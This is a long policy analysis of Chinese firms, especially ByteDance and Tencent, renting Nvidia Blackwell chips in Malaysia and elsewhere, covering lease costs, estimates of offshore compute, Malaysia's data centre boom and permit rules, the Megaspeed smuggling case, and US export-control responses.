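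The number of Tencent's chips is ambiguous. A "GB300" is a module with two GPUs, so 6,000 modules would hold 12,000 GPUs. But news reports often use the name for the GPUs themselves, so 6,000 GPUs is the safer reading.

### What rental prices suggest about the Malaysian deal

Tencent's largest known overseas lease from a US cloud company is with Oracle. It covers about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centers for five years and costs about $7 billion, according to Dina's *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026) and people who spoke to the Financial Times. Tencent executives said the company would first use the computing power to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models, then to run them. Its cloud business might later rent the capacity to others.

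The reported price works out at $70,000 per chip over the five years:

- $7 billion ÷ 100,000 chips ÷ 5 years = $14,000 per chip per year
- $14,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = about $1.60 per hour

This happens to equal the minimum rent, $1.60, that would recover the Malaysian cluster's hardware cost over five years, before running costs and interest. ByteDance would have to pay Aolani more than that to cover those expenses. Oracle has them too, so many of its chips are probably cheaper than the B200, or the reported figures are rough.

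The Japanese deal is a closer comparison because it also involves B200s. At $80,000 per chip, 36,000 chips would cost ByteDance about $2.9 billion, somewhat more than the hardware itself. That price depends on the length of the contract, which Tan does not give, but Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

Short-term rental was much more expensive by late 2026. One price index put a B300 at $7.19 per hour, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). At that price, renting 36,000 chips for a year would cost nearly $2.3 billion. The B300 is faster than the B200, but the price difference is large enough that a long lease signed in early 2026 could have saved ByteDance a lot of money.

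Tencent is paying Oracle about 30 percent, or roughly $2.1 billion, in advance. Tencent's chief financial officer blamed such prepayments and heavy spending on AI infrastructure for its negative cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. A large deposit from ByteDance to Aolani, if there was one, would therefore have been normal for the market.

The main deals compare as follows. The H100-equivalents assume 2.5 per B200.

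| Customer | Owner and location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned in March 2026; unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Owner unknown, Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | 17,500 | Under consideration in March 2026; press report |
| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,760 | In use; filings, plus the Financial Times for the link to ByteDance |
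| ByteDance | Nscale, Iceland | Unknown | Unknown | In use; press reports |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Over 15,000 | Planned; unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Agreed in December 2025; Tan |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | Unknown | Signed in 2026; unnamed sources |

ByteDance's three deals with known chip counts total about 113,000 H100-equivalents, four-fifths of them in Aolani's Malaysian cluster. The true total is probably much higher. ChinaTalk considers a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, the largest uncertainty in its estimate of all the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

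### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

No government or company publishes a total for Chinese rentals of foreign chips. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. The standard counts of chip ownership leave rentals out. For example, the totals for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* exclude both rented offshore computing and smuggled chips.

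ChinaTalk made the most detailed estimate, in an article that followed the Journal's March 2026 story. It added up the chips that Chinese companies own or can use and converted them to H100-equivalents:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
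| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

Rented chips are the largest of the four sources. If the other three central estimates are right, rentals make up 25 percent of the total at the low end of their range and 50 percent at the high end. The Malaysian cluster, if Aolani built all of it, would be about 9 percent of the central estimate for rentals.

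ChinaTalk estimated the rentals with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value from a plausible range for each unknown number and adds the values up. The spread of the totals gives the range of the estimate. The inputs included clusters dedicated to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Some ranges came from tender documents and press reports. The simulation also scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

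This multiplier is the hardest part to defend because there is no obvious way to measure what remains undiscovered. ChinaTalk calls this part of the work "the mother of all uncertainties." The simulation combines the analyst's assumptions, so its range would be too narrow if the analyst was too confident in them.

King instead started with all the advanced chips that companies bought from 2022 to the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents.
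Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million. King then subtracted the computing power that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers, which left 11 million. After looking more closely at the smaller buyers, King estimated that customers could rent about 9 million commercially.

The 9 million is an upper bound, which Chinese companies would reach only if they rented every available chip in the world. King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from published reports of Chinese rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

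King writes that rentals could already be increasing China's computing power by more than 60 percent. This nearly agrees with ChinaTalk's 36 percent, which is the rented share of the total. If a company owns 100 chips and rents 60 more, the rented chips are 37.5 percent of the 160 it can use.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use many of the same press reports. If journalists have missed a large group of deals, King's lower bound omits them too, and ChinaTalk's estimate accounts for them only through its multiplier. Both also came out before Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips and Nscale's $3 billion in leases became public. Some reported projects were only plans, however, and counting these as finished clusters would make the estimates too high.

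A second ChinaTalk article checked the total of 2.8 million from the demand side. It estimated that China would need 558,000 H100-equivalents for all its AI work. It then assumed that only 20 percent of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between jobs, and divided by 0.20 to get 2.8 million. Assuming 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would have given 1.9 million. This check can rule out very small or very large totals, but it can't be used to tell how many of the chips are rented.

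Everlyn and colleagues write in SemiAnalysis that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds and separately lease data center space abroad. SemiAnalysis expects the leased capacity to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. The leased space could hold ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so this figure can't be converted precisely into H100-equivalents. But the number of rented GPUs is consistent with ChinaTalk's range, particularly if many are Blackwells.

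### What losing access would mean

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually has a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, The Business Times reported in late November 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. The new US license rule had taken effect a week earlier.

The claim implies that Moonshot gets roughly half of its computing power abroad, at the top of the range ChinaTalk's numbers give for all Chinese companies. This estimate assumes that computing power alone determines how quickly Moonshot can produce a model, so losing half of its supply would double the time to a release. The real share could be higher, because some of the six months goes into work that more chips would not speed up, such as collecting data and fixing software.

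The forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot might keep part of its foreign supply or find more chips in China. ByteDance might lose less time than Moonshot because it is much larger and has more hardware in China, but no comparable forecast for ByteDance is public.

Chips may not be the only cause of delays at Chinese AI developers. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but did not. One person told the newspaper that this was partly because of better protection against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. The same person said the new restrictions on computing power could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

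Better methods can make up for some missing chips. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI can get similar results with less memory and less computation per answer. But a competitor with more chips could use the same design to train a larger model.

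Some Chinese developers were already short of computing power before the rule. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day trip that included a visit to Moonshot's headquarters, concludes that shortages were holding Chinese AI back. It cites one estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

### Whether Chinese chips could replace the rented ones

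Chinese chips could probably handle much of the work of serving models in China, but there are too few of them to replace the rented chips soon. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip unit has supplied another 470,000, but these are much slower and add the equivalent of only 70,500 H100s. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and others account for most of the rest.

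Replacing the 1,026,000 rented H100-equivalents would take about 1.34 million 910Cs, roughly twice as many as ChinaTalk counts in China. Replacing the Malaysian cluster alone would take about 118,000, or 18 percent of those in China, which other Chinese companies are already using. These numbers assume that the chips perform as their makers promise, which ChinaTalk warns is especially uncertain for Chinese hardware.

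New production is unlikely to close the gap quickly. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, so a memory shortage limits how many chips can be finished even when a factory can make enough processors.

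Chinese-made chips have replaced foreign ones most in serving AI models to users. Chinese companies also bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which suit serving well. ChinaTalk estimates that serving all of China's AI users takes about 431,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the Chinese-made total. So for now, a company that lost its foreign chips could still serve its users in China.

That margin could disappear quickly. The number of tokens that AI models process worldwide has grown about fivefold each year. If Chinese demand grew as fast in 2026, serving it would take nearly 2.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, more than twice ChinaTalk's count of all Chinese-made chips. Companies would then have fewer chips left at home for training.

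Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, partly because of their software faults. The second ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese developers need a dedicated training pool of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, made up of their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. The Malaysian cluster would have 70 percent as much computing power as that pool.

ChinaTalk's estimate for training, however, is probably too low. It allows for 298 million H100-equivalent hours of training a year nationwide, based on DeepSeek's disclosed figure for V3, raised by half to allow for underreporting. One run of 10^26 operations would use about 69 million hours at 40 percent efficiency, so the total would cover only four such runs a year for five major developers, ten smaller ones and several state organizations. If Chinese companies now train at that scale, they need a larger pool of fast chips than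 ChinaTalk assumed, and the Malaysian cluster would be a smaller part of it.

Huawei's chips are also a poor replacement outside China for now. Chinese suppliers are severely short of AI chips to export, according to Tan, and Beijing is pressing Chinese technology companies to use more of them at home. ByteDance could therefore move some work from Malaysia to Ascend chips in China more easily than Aolani could fill a Malaysian data center with Ascends. Moving work to China would help with training but do less for ByteDance's foreign customers, whose requests would have to travel to China and back.

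## Malaysia as a host for Chinese companies' computing

About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates in Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Most of the country's capacity is in Johor, the southern state across the strait from Singapore. The Malaysian cluster's racks would need 60 to 65 megawatts, or roughly 9 percent of the capacity serving the Chinese market.

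### Why data centers gathered in Johor

Singapore's limits on data centers pushed much of this construction to Malaysia. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their energy use, according to the property news site Mingtiandi. It resumed approvals in 2022 under strict conditions, according to Huxiu's *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026), a Chinese business article that compiles figures from brokers, banks and utilities. In August 2026 Singapore divided 200 megawatts, enough for two or three clusters the size of ByteDance's, among four operators and required them to get at least half their power from green sources.

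Land and electricity are also much cheaper in Johor than in Singapore. Industrial land costs $17 to $33 per square foot in Johor and $600 to $900 in Singapore, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures that Huxiu quotes. A kilowatt-hour of electricity costs $0.10 to $0.12 in Johor and $0.178 to $0.281 in Singapore.

Hardware costs more than electricity in a data center full of Blackwell chips, although Huxiu treats land and power as a data center's two largest costs. At an average draw of 60 megawatts, the Malaysian cluster would use about 526 million kilowatt-hours a year. At mid-range prices, that would cost about $58 million in Johor and $121 million in Singapore. Choosing Johor would therefore save about $63 million a year, while the hardware would cost at least $500 million a year if spread over five years. Electricity is even cheaper in Indonesia, at less than $0.07 per kilowatt-hour,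 but a company with billions of dollars of chips on order probably cares more about how soon it can switch them on.

One of Johor's advantages is a fast track for grid connections run by Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the national electricity company. It cut the wait from 36 months to as little as 12, and 33 projects had used it by March 2026, Huxiu reports. In October TNB pledged to connect approved data centers within one year, according to The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026). Developers with Chinese backgrounds finish a campus in 8 to 12 months, against 24 to 36 for Western competitors, because factories assemble much of it in advance. Equipment can still delay them, since large transformers take 29 to 48 months to arrive.

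Many of the region's subsea cables land in Singapore, and Johor is close enough to use them. A signal takes less than five milliseconds to travel between Singapore and Nusajaya, a data center district in Johor. The speed makes little difference to training, but it lets an operator in Johor serve customers abroad about as quickly as one in Singapore.

Companies that qualify for the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone pay corporate tax of 5 percent for up to 15 years. A separate Malaysian technology status can add five to ten tax-free years. Huxiu notes that such tax breaks are common in Southeast Asia, so they alone probably led few companies to choose Malaysia.

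*Malaysia's Data Center Boom* credits the government with speeding up permits and supporting infrastructure such as desalination plants. It also lists Malaysia's strong relations with both the United States and China as an advantage, which reduced political risk for companies operating there. The US rule of November 2026 has weakened that advantage.

### How much capacity Malaysia has

Figures for Malaysia's data centre capacity differ widely because they measure different things. *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (Foo, 2026) gives figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield for the first half of the year. *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (NewPages, 2026) gives national estimates from JLL, another property firm. The largest figure comes from the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, cited in *‘Sudden chill amid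 a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

| What the figure counts | Megawatts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating in Johor | 1,110 | First half of 2026 | Foo |
| Under construction in Johor | 602 | First half of 2026 | Foo |
| Planned in Johor, construction not started | 2,486 | First half of 2026 | Foo |
| Under construction in all Malaysia | 1,039 | First half of 2026 | Foo |
| Operating in all Malaysia | About 1,025 | End of 2025 | NewPages |
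| Forecast to operate in all Malaysia | About 2,100 | End of 2026 | NewPages |
| Planned in all Malaysia, beyond sites under construction | 4,000 | 2026 | NewPages |
| Grid connections that TNB has approved | 8,300 | March 2026 | Huxiu |
| Grid connections already live | 4,500 | March 2026 | Huxiu |
| Power that data centers actually drew | 1,054 | March 2026 | Huxiu |
| Maximum demand of 117 data centers | About 23,500 | November 2026 | Mustaffa |

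JLL counts 1,500 megawatts of data center capacity under construction in Johor, while Cushman & Wakefield counts 602. The two property firms may differ on when a planned site counts as under construction.

The minister's figure of 23,500 megawatts is a poor measure of existing capacity. Mustaffa writes that Malaysia "has" 117 data centers, but *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes them as approved projects. In March, data centers were drawing less than a twentieth of the 23,500 megawatts. They were using only 23 percent of the capacity of their live grid connections, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Some unused connection capacity is normal, because operators need six months to a year to fill a new building with servers.

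Only 0.7 percent of Johor's operating data center capacity was vacant in mid-2026, according to Huxiu. A company that wanted 60 megawatts at short notice would therefore have had to reserve a building before it was complete.

### ByteDance, other Chinese tenants and their landlords

ByteDance had a large site in Johor years before the Aolani plan. In October 2022, it and Bridge Data Centres opened the first of three buildings in MY06, a 110-megawatt project in Sedenak, according to *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022) from the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), a government agency. Baxtel's directory entry *Bridge DC* lists three more buildings there with ByteDance as anchor tenant, the main customer around which a developer plans a site. Bridge says the full campus has 15 buildings.

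Bridge's parent was Chindata, a Chinese data center company whose largest tenant had historically been ByteDance, according to Mingtiandi. In 2024, ByteDance planned to invest about $2.4 billion more in Malaysia. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* says ByteDance allocated $350 million for data centers, apparently under the same plan. The $2.4 billion plan is separate from the Malaysian cluster, which has a similar reported cost but came almost two years later.

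Alibaba Cloud opened two data centers in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). By late November it had opened a third there, its sixth in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) says Alibaba is betting on replacements for foreign AI chips there, which would make the site less dependent on US licenses than ByteDance's plan. Tencent Cloud plans a group of data centers in Johor, its first in Malaysia, according to TechNode's *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor* (2026).

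DayOne, which owns the large Nusajaya site, is based in Singapore but began as the overseas business of the Chinese data center company GDS. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) in October 2026, doubling the financing for its Johor sites. Epoch AI estimates that Nusajaya uses H100 and B300 chips. Since the chips' owner is unknown, DayOne's Chinese origins are not evidence that a Chinese company uses them.

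Chinese tenants in Johor do more than train AI models. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centers also run social media and e-commerce services, which would be less exposed to restrictions on AI chips. The estimate that half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market therefore does not mean that half of it is rented Nvidia chips.

### The site of the Malaysian cluster

The location of the Malaysian cluster is not publicly known. Aolani has said its planned 580 megawatts in the country will be at multiple sites, but Xinhua's report on the plan names none of them.

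Huxiu says, without citing a source, that ByteDance's MY06 campus is due to hold about 36,000 B200s. The Journal gives the same number, so Huxiu may have combined the Journal's story with ByteDance's best-known site in Malaysia. In the same sentence, Huxiu puts the investment promised for MY06 at 11.5 billion ringgit (roughly $2.4 billion at 2024 exchange rates), which may actually be ByteDance's planned investment in the whole country.

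MY06 is still a plausible site because ByteDance has used the campus since 2022 and Bridge is adding buildings. The cluster and its cooling would need 84 to 91 of the original three buildings' 110 megawatts, leaving little for ByteDance's existing use, so the cluster would probably need one of the newer buildings.

Who leases the hall could also affect how regulators view the rental. Aolani would control access to the servers if it held the lease. If ByteDance held it, ByteDance's staff or landlord might decide who could enter, and Aolani would have a weaker claim to be the real operator.

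### Malaysia's permit rule and its enforcement

Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips. Since July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, it has required a permit for US-origin AI chips to leave the country, even if they are only passing through, Teoh reports.

ByteDance's plan would not require such a permit, because the racks would stay in Malaysia. Malaysian regulations also do not require data centers to reveal their end users, so these rules would not oblige Aolani to tell the government if it rented 36,000 chips to ByteDance.

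The lack of import records makes the permit rule hard to enforce even against smugglers. If officials do not know how many chips came in, or who received them, they cannot easily tell when some are missing. An import license would have given Malaysia a list of importers. Johari told parliament on December 1, 2026, that the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers and that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

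The main test of enforcement has been Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies it. The Malaysian government's account of its own inquiries changed several times in November 2026:

- On November 10, Johari said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request.
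- On November 13, the trade ministry said it had not cleared the company. It was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and whether they had done so legally.
- By November 18, Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, according to Reuters.
- On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. The ministry had MIDA notify data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

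Police had started looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips much earlier, in April 2025, according to a report linked in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). On November 19, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a wider review under Malaysian law. The review is meant to determine whether chips that entered or passed through the country were re-exported and, if so, whether legally.

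MIDA's notice about Megaspeed goes further than the permit rule by covering who may use a data center as well as what may leave one. Malaysia has thus been willing to act against tenants, but in this case only against companies that the United States had already blacklisted, which did not include ByteDance.

### How the government responded to Washington

In 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying reports about the Chinese engineers who brought hard drives to rented servers. The plan described in the Journal's March 2026 story broke no Malaysian import or permit rule, so those rules gave the ministry no obvious grounds to stop it. The November 2026 rule then required US licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia.

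Johari first told data centers to comply. He said on November 18 that the rule would give investors "clear direction", but that he did not know how it would affect companies' financing. He said Malaysia would ask US officials to explain the licensing and the treatment of services to third parties, then inform all 117 projects. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and would need names and shipping documents before acting.

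Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on December 1. Malaysia is prepared to accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. It will not accept similar limits on companies from other countries, or any condition that stops Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own market. Anwar said he had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

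The headline could mislead readers interested in data centers. The condition Anwar was ready to accept concerns chips that American companies make in Malaysia, while Aolani would import its chips. He was also describing a position in continuing negotiations, and in the quoted remarks he did not commit Malaysia to stopping Chinese companies from renting Aolani's chips.

### What Malaysia gains

Data center and cloud projects accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. That was 35.2 percent of the total. In 2021, data centers accounted for 1.25 billion ringgit, or 0.4 percent.

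The growth may have slowed before the US rule. Teoh puts data center approvals for the first half of 2026 at 95.8 billion ringgit, which leaves less than 28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of almost 48 billion for the first two. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, since a few large projects can change the total.

Approved investment also overstates what reaches the local economy, because much of the money pays for imported equipment. In ByteDance's case, the reported $2.5 billion for hardware would go mainly to Aivres and its suppliers. Malaysia would benefit more from spending on the building and electricity. AI data centers earn $200 to $250 per kilowatt each month, according to Huxiu. At that rate, 60 to 65 megawatts would bring the landlord $144 million to $195 million a year. Part of that could leave the country if the landlord were foreign, as Bridge and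 DayOne are.

Most of the jobs come during construction, since a finished data center needs far fewer people. The first MY06 building took about 2.2 million working hours over 314 days, according to MIDA. That comes to roughly 7,000 hours a day, or 700 people working ten-hour shifts.

Malaysian companies gain computing power only if operators rent some to them. Aolani says its next sites will support local demand as well as foreign customers, but a cluster that only ByteDance uses would add nothing to the local supply. Local businesses can also benefit by owning data centers, as does the conglomerate YTL, one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia.

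### Power, water and dependence on US decisions

Fortune (2025) estimates that a data center of 40 to 50 megawatts can use as much electricity as about 125,000 homes. By that measure, the Malaysian cluster, which draws 50 to 73 megawatts on average, would use as much as roughly 140,000 to 200,000 homes. Johor's electricity comes mostly from coal, and cooling takes more energy near the equator than in colder countries.

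Malaysia has enough power for the next two years despite growing demand, according to Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*. Whether supply will be sufficient after that is harder to judge because so many approved projects may never reach full load. TNB is spending 43 billion ringgit on modernizing the grid. Its power generation subsidiary and DayOne are studying up to 1.5 gigawatts of dedicated generation for a planned site in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, according to Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*.

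Water is also a local problem. Malaysia's water regulator has warned of widespread shortages within five years, even without extra demand from data centers, Fortune reported. The cluster's water use would depend on its cooling. Liquid-cooled racks recirculate their water, but a site can still lose a lot if it removes heat by evaporation. Huxiu puts Amazon's use at 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour and Johor's limit at 1.4. If the cluster's computers drew 45 megawatts on average, they would use about 75 million liters a year at Amazon's rate and 550 million at the limit, enough to fill about 220 Olympic swimming pools.

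Malaysian data centers' dependence on US policy hurt their financing and their owners' share prices within days. By November 13, when companies were only expecting new US controls, banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers, executives told Teoh. They expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, the parent of YTL's data center business, lost an eighth of its market value that week, or 5.5 billion ringgit, as investors worried about its links to Megaspeed. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19 percent during trading because of the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

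Malaysia cannot easily replace either the United States or China. The United States supplies the chips and was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit. China provides many of the customers and invested about 38 billion ringgit. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that American lawmakers want to add export controls to the annual defense bill, which could bring further US restrictions.

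A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never appear. Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early, half of it for Chinese clients, and expected the profits to outweigh any penalty for not using it. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but it helps explain why approved capacity is so much larger than actual load. TNB is partly protected because data centers sign five-year contracts to pay for power whether or not they use it. But transformers and transmission lines last for decades, so TNB would need other users for them if the Chinese customers did not return.

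## How Nvidia, US officials and Congress responded

In March 2026, Nvidia responded to questions about the Malaysian plan by defending offshore clouds in general. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules "by design" allow companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries, and that winning those clouds' business would bring the US tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs. The spokesperson added that export controls had already given China's market to foreign competitors and that the US should not repeat the mistake across Asia.

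Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that Nvidia had confirmed it had "no objections," and TechRepublic repeated the claim, but it is stronger than the quoted remarks support.

The phrase "by design" is only partly right. BIS had exempted cloud computing in published opinions long before it restricted AI chips, and it left those opinions in place. But ByteDance also had this opening in March 2026 partly because BIS had decided, less than a year earlier, not to enforce its own Diffusion Rule, which would have given it some control over a shipment of this size. TechRepublic called this opening a central weakness in the controls.

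### The arguments for and against renting to Chinese companies

If Aolani bought the whole cluster, more than $2.5 billion would go to Aivres and its suppliers, above all Nvidia. For comparison, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). TechRepublic cites a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance planned to buy about $14 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed the sales.

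A ban on such rentals would cost Nvidia this money only if nobody else wanted the chips. While demand exceeds supply, another cloud company would probably buy the same racks at a similar price, and ByteDance and Aolani would bear most of the loss.

Scarcity also puts two of Nvidia's stated principles in tension. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Selling 36,000 Blackwell chips to a cloud in Malaysia serves the first principle but works slightly against the second when chips are short.

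The warning about foreign competitors is more persuasive over the long term. An Asian cloud company that cannot get Nvidia chips might turn to Huawei, which would gain revenue and engineers who know its software. For now Huawei has few chips to export, so a Malaysian operator cut off from Nvidia would more likely leave its data center empty than fill it with Huawei's Ascend chips. That could change if Huawei's production grew.

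A related argument is that rental keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their code for Nvidia's software, and moving it to other chips takes time. Washington could therefore threaten to cut off access. But that threat is weaker if China can prepare for it, and Beijing was already pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

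Rented chips are also easier to take away than sold ones. Aolani could close ByteDance's accounts in minutes, whereas US officials could do little about 36,000 Blackwells in a ByteDance building in China. But ByteDance would keep any models it had already trained, and it could copy a two-terabyte model to China in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. With the full cluster to itself, it could also finish two training runs of 10^26 operations, and most of a third, within the 90 days that the November 2026 rule gives existing data centers to get a license.

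Aolani, a Singapore company, would also have the power to cut off access. The US government could pressure Aolani by threatening its supply of new chips, but it could not switch off the racks itself.

Supporters of rental can also point out that the chips stay outside China, where the Chinese government could not seize them for a military laboratory, and that American officials could ask Malaysia to let them visit the data center. Critics reply that the controls exist to limit what Chinese organizations can compute, and a training run in Malaysia produces the same model as one in Beijing. An inspector can count racks, and an operator can see how heavily the chips are used, but neither can tell from this whether a general-purpose model will be used in a shopping app or a weapons program.

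The critics' case is strong for training models but weaker for serving them to users. When ByteDance uses a rented chip to answer a question from an app user in Brazil, it gets no new model to keep, and the benefit ends when it loses access. A rule could in principle allow serving and require a license for training, but it would be difficult to enforce. Reinforcement learning consists largely of the same work as serving, and ByteDance reportedly wanted the cluster for both research and customers.

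### What Washington did before the autumn

TechRepublic and Tom's Hardware quoted no American official or lawmaker on the ByteDance deal in March. Tom's Hardware wrote that many lawmakers were uneasy about Chinese companies using American chips in the cloud, but named none of them.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, two months before the Journal's story. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS much of its authority, to let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, which describes how ByteDance's engineers would use the chips. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers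 of new US rule* (2026).

The Act would give the Commerce Department the tools to stop rentals, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026), but BIS would have to write the restrictions before any rental was stopped. The November 2026 rule requires licenses to supply hardware to certain data centers. The Act would let BIS regulate access to the chips directly, including chips that an owner already has and does not plan to replace.

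The House vote is also some evidence that the Malaysian plan was legal in March, because lawmakers would have had less reason to vote for a new power if they believed that BIS already had full control over rentals. This fits the usual reading of the rules, although Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was loosening the rules on direct sales. It had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds, according to a November 12, 2026, letter from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The two Democrats wrote that Nvidia would bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the government would collect a 25 percent tariff, and the chips would then go to China under an export license. They called this an unconstitutional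 export tax and opened an investigation.

That dispute was about chips sold to China. Chips rented in Malaysia received less attention until the autumn, when a suspected smuggling case made all of Nvidia's business in Southeast Asia a political problem.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that the United States suspects of diverting chips, has a similar profile to Aolani. Both companies were founded in 2023, have used data centers in Malaysia, and grew quickly. According to Free Malaysia Today, Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024.

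Republican Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Commerce Department to investigate in October 2025. His letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) summarized a New York Times investigation and described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, chips routed through a subsidiary of Inspur, and a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips earn no rent, so a large stock of them may be meant for shipment elsewhere. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as a delayed power connection.

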